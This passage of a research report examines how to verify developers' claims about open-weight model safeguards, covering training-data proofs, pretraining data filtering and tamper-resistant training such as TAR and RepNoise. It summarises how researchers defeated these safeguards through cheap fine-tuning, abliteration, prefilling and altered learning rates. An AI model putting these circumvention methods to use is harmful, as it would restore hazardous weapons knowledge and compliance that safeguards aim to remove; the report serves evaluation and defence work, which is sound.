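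The developer could also let evaluators test the unfiltered build on its premises. The evaluators could then repeat a comparison like Moonshot's with a larger test, or attack both builds.

Both arrangements depend on trusting the developer. The auditor can't be sure that the dataset they see is the one the developer used, and the evaluators can't be sure that the two builds differ only in the filtering. A dishonest developer could give the unfiltered build extra training in hacking to make the filter look effective. Ruling this out requires verifying which data produced the finished weights.

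### Proving what went into a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any procedure that does this a proof of training data. Theirs works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item in the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the item.
2. The developer combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed, which fixes the model's initial weights and the order of the data.
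3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at regular intervals.
4. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and data order match it.
5. The verifier tests a sample of the data on neighbouring checkpoints. Models briefly do better on text they have just seen, so each checkpoint should fit the data that came immediately before it unusually well.
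6. The verifier looks for suspicious jumps between checkpoints, retrains those segments and some others, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The seed prevents the developer from later inventing a different dataset that would produce the same weights. Changing even one document would reorder all the data, and the checkpoints would no longer match.

If the verifier tests 1% of the data, the memorisation checks in step 5 take only about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, and any retraining adds to that. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

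The method is weakest at detecting the kind of cheating that matters most here. A developer that falsely claims to have filtered its data has trained on documents it did not declare. The memorisation check can't find them because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Retraining can expose them, but only in the segments the verifier chooses to retrain. A developer that skipped filtering would probably be caught, since hazardous documents would be scattered through the whole run, but a modest number of such documents confined to a few segments could escape detection.

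The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the seed requires data that exists before training starts, so it could not have verified Moonshot's removal of security tasks from that stage. The method also requires developers to hand over their data and weights, which most would refuse. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) instead proposes giving the verifier only hashes and running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage.

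Newer systems catch more but slow down training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps a signed log of every update to the weights and replays about 1% of the updates during training. For a model with two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. If replay were the only check, a cheat that affected ten updates would go undetected about 90% of the time, and one that affected 300 would go undetected about 5% of the time. The log can also show whether a given text was absent from the training data, but only if the developer discloses that data. Even then, other texts in the data could contain the same information. The log has to be kept during training, so the system can't help with models that already exist.

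In *OPEN-1B*, the company Gensyn describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose entire training anyone can check step by step (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Normally, different chips round numbers differently, so a replay of the training never matches exactly, and a developer can hide a small cheat in the discrepancy. Gensyn made every chip round the same way and published all the data. Training cost about five times as much as usual.

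Developers who want to keep their data secret may prefer zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about secret information without revealing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a certain output, proofs that each training step followed the rules, and proofs of some overall property of the training. A filtering claim needs proof of the training steps, which takes a lot of computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that took about 15 minutes per step on a small image-recognition network. OPEN-1B is a much larger network, and even at that rate its 80,957 steps would take more than two years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers the easier case of fine-tuning. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that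 the technique can work even for the largest models.

Liang and colleagues avoid the expense by proving only how a model scores. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the result without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. Such a proof adds little when anyone can download the weights, but it might suit the unfiltered half of a matched pair. Moonshot could prove how that build scored on an outsider's test without sharing it. The proof would not show that the two builds were trained identically apart from the filter.

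| Claim | Available check | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Membership inference on the published weights | Almost nothing, since most texts seen once escape detection | At best, that some hazardous text got past the filter |
| Practice | Audit of the data pipeline | The filter works as described on the data the auditor saw | The filter is missing or weaker than described |
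| Practice | Proof of training data | The declared data produced the model, apart from possible small additions | The developer's account of its data is false or incomplete |
| Effect | Knowledge test on the released model | The score is low, for any of several reasons | The model has the knowledge, unless it used shortcuts or memorised the test |
| Effect | Matched pair | The filtering lowered the ability | Any effect was too small for the test to detect |
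| Robustness | Fine-tuning attacks by outsiders | The safeguard survived those attacks at that budget | The claim is false at that budget |

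## Does removing training data hold up when a model is fine-tuned?

Commercial developers rarely let anyone attack both a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so the best evidence comes from researchers who trained their own models. They found that filtering can resist tampering much better than safeguards added after training. But where anyone has estimated the cost of undoing the filtering, an attacker who already had the right data would need only about $100 of computing.

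### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models from scratch, each with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. Both filters used a blocklist of key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Checking the training documents against this blocklist took little compute and cleared more than 90% of them. The stricter filter removed all the rest, while the looser filter used a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples to keep those containing harmless biology.

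Before any tampering, the filtered models did no better than guessing on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, the post-training defence, lowered scores slightly further. Filtering did not reduce overall performance on tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and 53 subjects outside biology.

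The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents they had used to design the filter. Each run went through the documents twice, totalling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. In earlier work, attackers had consistently undone post-training defences within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as the models with post-training defences.

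Harmless fine-tuning can also destroy a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This resilience is an advantage for an open-weight model, because users often fine-tune it for ordinary purposes and could remove a weaker defence by accident.

Circuit breaking was better at stopping a model from using a hazardous passage in the prompt, which filtering cannot do. Models with both defences resisted several attacks better than models with either one, but no combination withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The researchers also added deliberately false biology documents to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

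### What 10,000 steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full run costs about $50, assuming that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues reported on two high-end chips covered all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170.

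O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas Maiwald and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost ability. The disagreement matters more to a rater who wants to quote the result than to an attacker, who could keep training for a few more dollars.

Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than paying for computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions behind WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result of training on it. So the protection from removing training data depends heavily on how scarce the hazardous text is, which a developer doesn't control.

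O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions, and none of their models could compete with other open models of the same size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models they tested. Someone could know the facts that WMDP-Bio tests without being able to plan an experiment or fix one that failed. The researchers also expect other attacks to work better than theirs.

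### Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained matched pairs of models, one with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its training data and one without. They used a small language model, fine-tuned to recognise such material, to score every document, and removed those above a threshold.

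Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of other abilities. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because it removed a third of the model's margin above the 25% expected from guessing. A rater who saw only the percentage might imagine a much larger change than 2.9 points. Even a perfect filter could have lowered the score by only 8.7 points, because the unfiltered model already scored close to chance.

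Two of the three filters worked about equally well. The third, which added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, slightly raised the hazardous score. This was surprising because the larger model had been the best at spotting harmful documents in a preliminary test, with an accuracy score of 0.96 out of 1. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real training data. A developer could therefore publish a high accuracy figure for a filter that doesn't lower the hazardous score.

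Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on the removed material, and they list this as future work. Their study supports a claim about the effect of one filter, but no claim about its robustness.

### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering whole documents misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless pages and discards harmless text along with the hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of the page. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while preserving knowledge of biology.

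Filtering individual tokens worked much better than filtering whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For the document-filtered model, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend for document filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, when they removed three of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code). Their explanation is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more from the specialist documents.

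A larger effect doesn't make the filter proportionally harder to undo. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to catch up with unfiltered ones, relative to their original training. They also compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to erase a subject after training by disrupting the model's internal representation of it. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Deep Ignorance, which also filtered documents, found a much larger, tenfold advantage.

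*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that filtering held up even less well. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical 20% of their training text, then fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. After roughly 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about the length of a novel, the filtered model predicted PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. *Deep Ignorance* tested about 3,000 times as much fine-tuning.

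Much of this gap probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so fine-tuning the filtered model on PubMed gave it training in the style of medical papers that the unfiltered model never had. A model can get better at predicting journal prose without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers, which are harder to answer correctly from style alone. Still, a rater shouldn't treat 300 million tokens as the amount of tampering that filtering withstands in general. Actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining raised Glarou and Jaggi's figure about twentyfold, but only to 2.1 million tokens.

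Rathi and Radford also tried to train their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered models learned the distinction, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer that filters documents may therefore find it harder to train the model afterwards to refuse only the requests it should.

### Models of DNA and proteins

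The clearest contrary evidence comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein or proposing new sequences. The developers of two such open-weight models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excluded viral data for safety reasons. Their claims are more specific than most of those made about language models. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that Evo 2's developers said they had left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

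Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. They tested whether it could identify mutations with a particular medically important effect in a virus that was not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than chance, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. The fine-tuned model also predicted viral genomes outside its training data slightly better than a control model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

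*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from fine-tuning the same model, Evo 2. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single high-end chip, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of an excluded viral species as well as it predicted harmless DNA, provided the fine-tuning data included close relatives of that species. With more distant relatives, the improvement was smaller or absent. In a separate test, about 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the result for a model trained without any such exclusion. Evo 2's internal activity contained some of the relevant information even before fine-tuning.

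A correlation of 0.164 is weak, and Wei and colleagues say their results do not show that Evo 2 poses a real-world threat. Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2, so neither could tell how much ability the exclusion had removed.

Maiwald and colleagues filled this gap by training a protein model with and without viral proteins in its training data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their team included staff from UK AISI, which had also contributed to Deep Ignorance. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much at predicting mutations in other proteins.

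The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences, and for some other families the filter barely changed the predictions of mutations. A developer could truthfully report a significant average effect even if its filter had little effect on predictions for the viruses that worried people most.

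Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. It took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the original training. For the largest model, the computing cost was between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so exactly how the cost rises with size is uncertain. They also did not test cheaper attacks, which may exist.

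The attacks in this experiment and in Deep Ignorance have similar computing costs, even though the results seem to conflict. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "not durable" when an attack costs about $80. O'Brien and colleagues call it state-of-the-art when an attack costs perhaps $50 to $170, because the alternatives fail even sooner. Both descriptions are fair, so a rater has to decide whether to credit a safeguard for outperforming other safeguards or for stopping a plausible attacker.

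The larger difference is in the data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably exclude the cost of finding them from their estimate, but useful text about biological weapons may be harder to assemble. Their estimate also leaves out the skill needed to fine-tune a model, which some attackers lack. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that language models can help with fine-tuning. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse biological models but does not block them.

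### Why the subject matters

Filtering seems to work best when an ability depends on specific facts found in relatively few documents. Much of the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio is like this. A model that has never read about a particular laboratory method will struggle to work it out from unrelated text. Maiwald and colleagues saw something similar with proteins. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the model's performance on the others hardly changed.

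For toxic language, however, O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not *propensities*, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request. Insulting someone doesn't require rare facts, and neither would writing a threatening message or a simple scam, so a filter for hazardous biology is no evidence of protection against these uses.

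Exploit-writing probably falls somewhere in between. Facts about particular kinds of software flaw help, but so does general coding skill, which Moonshot credited with part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Roland and colleagues' success with cybersecurity doesn't refute this, because they measured how well models predicted cybersecurity papers, not whether the models could break into systems. They also acknowledge that cleanly separating a dangerous ability from a useful one may be impossible when the two overlap heavily.

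An attacker may also depend less on the removed text in cybersecurity. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a model can learn from its own attempts, while checking a biological method usually takes a laboratory. It isn't clear how much this would help an attacker in practice. OpenAI saw almost no improvement when it trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, though gpt-oss is weaker than the models available now.

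Biology is not perfectly separable from related subjects either. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine also hurt performance on biology questions, about a third as much as on medical ones. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage in ordinary chemistry and biology. Developers who want a model useful to biologists therefore have a reason to filter lightly, and outsiders usually can't see where they set the threshold.

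### How much credibility can "we filtered" borrow?

A developer that says only "we filtered hazardous biology data" can fairly cite these studies as evidence that filtering can work. They show that it can reduce a model's knowledge of a fact-heavy subject with little damage elsewhere, so the claim is plausible and the practice worthwhile.

Published results vary too much to show how large an effect a developer's filtering had. O'Brien and colleagues reduced one score to chance. Chen and colleagues' chosen filter lowered a score by 2.9 points, and one of their alternatives gave a slightly worse result than no filtering. OpenAI found no sizable effect from halving gpt-oss's biology datasets.

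How well filtering holds up depends largely on how many hazardous documents the filter misses. Roland and colleagues tested this by labelling only half of their training data, so that hazardous documents in the other half stayed in. The resulting model did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this also removes more harmless text. If a developer discloses neither the filter's error rate nor how much text it removed, a rater cannot tell whether the filter was thorough.

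The statement can rely even less on published research for its claims about robustness. O'Brien and colleagues found resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in small models whose data they had filtered at every stage. That result does not apply to a model whose developer filtered only the later stages, because fine-tuning might revive knowledge from pretraining. Nobody has published a comparable attack on a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models at the scale of today's leading open models.

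In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, said of the large AI companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." Developers could make their claims easier to assess without revealing their data. O'Brien and colleagues have published the code for their filter. A company that ran it on the data from every stage of training and reported how much it removed would have much stronger grounds for claiming similar results. It would still need to show that the filter works for a model of its size.

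## Does tamper-resistant training hold up under attack?

Tamper-resistant training has a poor record so far. Researchers have retested 12 defences that developers add to a model after pretraining, and found at least one attack that got past each one. Some had looked strong in their developers' own tests, but small changes to those tests reversed the result.

### How TAR works

The defence that other researchers have retested most often is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed it mainly to stop a model from regaining knowledge related to weapons. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and applied an ordinary safeguard that pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards random values. Fine-tuning quickly undoes a safeguard like this,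 so TAR then hardens it by rehearsing attacks:

1. An inner loop takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. TAR measures how well the attacked model now predicts hazardous text.
3. An outer loop changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text much as it was.
4. The process repeats 750 times with varied attacks.

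In symbols, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training attacks $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, is low when the attacked model still fails on the hazardous text $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, is low when the model predicts the harmless text $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ well and its internal activity on that text has barely changed. The two $\lambda$ values, which Tamirisa and colleagues set to 4 and 1, control the balance between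 resistance and general ability.

The outer loop has to calculate how changing $\theta$ would alter the result of a whole attack. Doing this exactly through 64 steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It finds the change that would make the attacked model worse on hazardous text and applies that change to the original weights.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ also matters. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fall back to a low level. They instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at all 64 steps.

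### What the developers reported

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps, and wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps. The undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio. The TAR model scored 24.0% before the attacks, about the level of guessing, and an average of 31.3% after them. Every other defence in the comparison averaged at least 57%. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%, and it failed against two of the attacks. Both used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

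In the conference version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) make the smaller claim that TAR withstands "hundreds of steps". Most of the 26 attacks in the paper's biology tests last 500 steps, and the average score after an attack is 35.2%.

Six of the 26 attacks brought the score above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, almost the undefended model's 70.5%. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so 68% describes the protection better than the 35% average does.

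### Small changes to the test reversed the result

Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and an older defence called RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful requests into noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi's team began by repeating the original attacks, with the original code, on the models that both sets of developers had released.

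For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues changed only the order of the attack data, shuffling it where the original code had kept it fixed, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. The original result was within the range of the five runs, so the developers had reported it correctly, but they had seen only one result when results vary widely between runs.

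TAR had the same problem. Its developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each attack scored above 60%.

Other ordinary changes also weakened the defences. Attacks worked more reliably with a widely used fine-tuning program than with the developers' own code. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. They did no fine-tuning in this test, so the knowledge was already in the released model. A second version of TAR fixed this particular weakness.

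TAR also failed when fine-tuning started with smaller steps. Qi and colleagues noticed that attacks on the TAR model often began with a huge jump in error, which seemed to damage the model before it could relearn anything. The smaller steps avoided this jump, and the model then recovered its knowledge smoothly. This looks much like the flaw that Tamirisa and colleagues had seen in the earlier method and tried to avoid.

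In the most revealing test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the harmless text that TAR was not supposed to affect, and the biology score largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Both defences must have hidden the knowledge or behaviour rather than removed it, because the harmless text could not have taught it to the models.

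TAR had side effects that its developers' tests had missed. The second version often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also complied with 18.8% of a standard set of harmful requests unrelated to weapons knowledge, compared with 4.3% for the undefended model. Training it to forget one subject had apparently weakened its refusals on other subjects.

Qi and colleagues recommend that testers repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result, use well-tested attack software, check for many kinds of side effect, and claim resistance only to the kinds of attack tested. They also warn against judging resistance by the number of attacks a model survives. Of TAR's original 28 attacks, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, so surviving most of them was weaker evidence of resistance than it sounded. In RepNoise's evaluation,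 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

### Broader tests in 2026

Later tests covered more defences and searched harder for attacks that worked. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine types of attack on 21 open-weight models. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

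All 21 models scored at least 0.74 under their most effective attacks, and undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. TAR lowered the worst score the most, by 0.12, but the TAR model's accuracy on the general knowledge test was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's general ability but lowered the worst score by only 0.01.

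Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. In a smaller trial with undefended models, fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. These tests measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, not whether they had lost hazardous knowledge, which was TAR's main purpose.

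*TamperTest* does measure this. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that testing a model only before and after an attack misses how quickly it gives way. A safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They therefore test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate a *tamper-resistance integral*:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

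$\text{Safety}(t)$ is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong after $t$ steps, and $\text{Capability}(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them prevents a model from scoring well by losing its general capability. The published scores are all below 0.4, so they must be averages over the attack, not raw totals.

TAR came last of 11 models, with a score given as 0.145 in the ranking but 0.161 in the accompanying text. It got about 92% of the biology questions wrong during the attacks, whereas guessing would get 75% wrong. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, which would fit its very low score on the general tests. A Llama model with another defence, latent adversarial training (LAT), scored 0.321, and an undefended model from a slightly newer Llama release scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so this gap is too small to show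 that LAT helped.

The integral is more useful for comparing the two models in a matched pair than for ranking unrelated models, because a model that never learned much biology gets a high safety score whether or not it resists tampering. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, ranked first.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and most similar defences train models against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but attackers can use other methods. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two that don't involve training the model in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. *Abliteration* edits the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusing, and *prefilling* supplies the beginning of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

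They applied these attacks to TAR and to SEAM, a newer defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. On three sets of harmful requests, the SEAM model complied with 0% to 2% before the attacks and 73% to 96% after abliteration. TAR did better, with compliance rising from 5% to 26% on one set and from 4% to 62% on another. Its result on the third set is unclear because one table gives 33% after abliteration and another gives 77% for what should be the same search.

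This refutation is less direct than Qi and colleagues'. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM models, and both defences were built to resist fine-tuning. TAR's developers had also reported only a modest benefit when they used it to protect refusals. A developer could still truthfully claim that SEAM resists fine-tuning, but that would offer little protection if attackers don't need to fine-tune the model.

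Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the defences' training, which reduced the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Training against a known attack helps somewhat, but this result doesn't show how well the defences would resist a new one.

### How the attack budget changes the result

Developers usually state the attack budget as a number of fine-tuning steps, but other settings, such as the learning rate, can matter more. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked a TAR model at several learning rates. Its biology score was only 30.7% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but reached 60.9% after about 126 steps at the next lowest. A developer who tested only the lowest rate could therefore report resistance to 500 steps, when an attacker who tried both rates would need about a quarter as many.

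The number of attempts also affects the success rate. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 variants of abliteration worked on it. On one set of requests, the SEAM model complied with 4% when attacked with one random variant, 39% with 20 random variants, and 73% with all 96. But an attacker could reach 58% with a single variant by first testing all 96 on other requests and choosing the best.

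Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the mix of training data. Hossain and colleagues tried a weak attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. After they tuned a defence called Booster to resist this attack, it lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned this way still allowed a score of at least 0.82. The weak attack reasonably represents what customers could do if a company let them fine-tune a hosted model but screened their data, whereas people who download the weights can use whatever data they like.

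Testers also have to decide how much damage to the model an attacker would accept. When Hossain and colleagues removed their 10% limit on this damage, some attacks made models more compliant but far less capable. One model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. Counting such attacks as successes would exaggerate the danger, because a compliant model with so little capability is not much use to an attacker.

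### A defence with a mathematical limit

Rosati and colleagues offer an explanation of how some of these defences work, and why an informed attacker can undo them. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, training has to take small steps or it overshoots. In the best case for an attacker using standard methods, the number of steps $k$ that guarantees an error within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is

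$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ is the destination and $L$ is a bound on the curvature. Multiplying $L$ by 10,000 makes training take about 100 times as many steps.

The SpecDef defence deliberately raises the curvature. It greatly enlarges a few components of selected layers and inserts an extra layer after each of those layers to cancel the effect. The model gives the same answers as before but becomes much harder to fine-tune. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds.

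Rosati and colleagues then prove a limit on their own method and on a broad class of others that work by slowing down training. An attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size. They therefore recommend such methods against accidental misuse, and say that stopping a determined attacker will require a different kind of defence. The proof does not cover data filtering.

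### How often have defences failed?

The table covers every defence that Qi and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, or Dahlgren and Muhamed retested. It omits SpecDef, which nobody in this group has retested, and the unlearning methods that Rosati and colleagues used for comparison. Where several teams tested a defence, it gives the most direct test of the developers' claim.

| Defence | Developers' claim or aim | Retest | Outcome |
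|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Withstands up to 5,000 steps, later reduced to hundreds | Qi and colleagues: developers' model and attacks, five runs each | Biology score above 60% in the best run of each attack |
| RepNoise | Refuses over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples | Qi and colleagues: developers' model and attacks, five runs each | Worst run about as harmful as no defence at two of three learning rates |
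| SEAM | Harmful fine-tuning ruins the model | Kuo and colleagues: retrained model, attacks without fine-tuning | Compliance rose from 0–2% to 73–96% |
| CRL, LAT, ReFAT, RR (circuit breaking) | Disrupt harmful processing or withstand interference with it | Hossain and colleagues: developers' models, nine attacks | Worst harmfulness score above 0.74 for each |
| Booster, RSN-Tune, SDD | Withstand harmful fine-tuning | Hossain and colleagues: rebuilt defences, nine attacks | Average score within 0.04 of no defence on two of three models |
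| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Withstand harmful fine-tuning | Hossain and colleagues: rebuilt defences, nine attacks | General ability collapsed on Llama models, which still scored 0.70 or more |

All 12 defences failed at least one strong attack. If they were a random sample of independent defences, the true survival rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. But the sample isn't random, because testers chose defences whose models or code they could obtain, and retests that break a defence are probably easier to publish. Several of the defences also share ideas, and most of the tests used Llama models with about eight billion parameters. The retests are not all fully independent either, since Stephen Casper, a member of the TamperBench team, helped develop LAT.

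A failure in the table also doesn't always mean the developers' claim was false. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of TAR, Booster, RSN-Tune and T-Vaccine had weaker attackers in mind. Only TAR and RepNoise faced a retest that stayed close to their developers' own attacks, and both failed it. Two defences are a tiny sample, but they are the most direct evidence on whether to believe a developer's own test results. A rater should expect a strong attacker to break a new defence of this type if no outsider has tested it.

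### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

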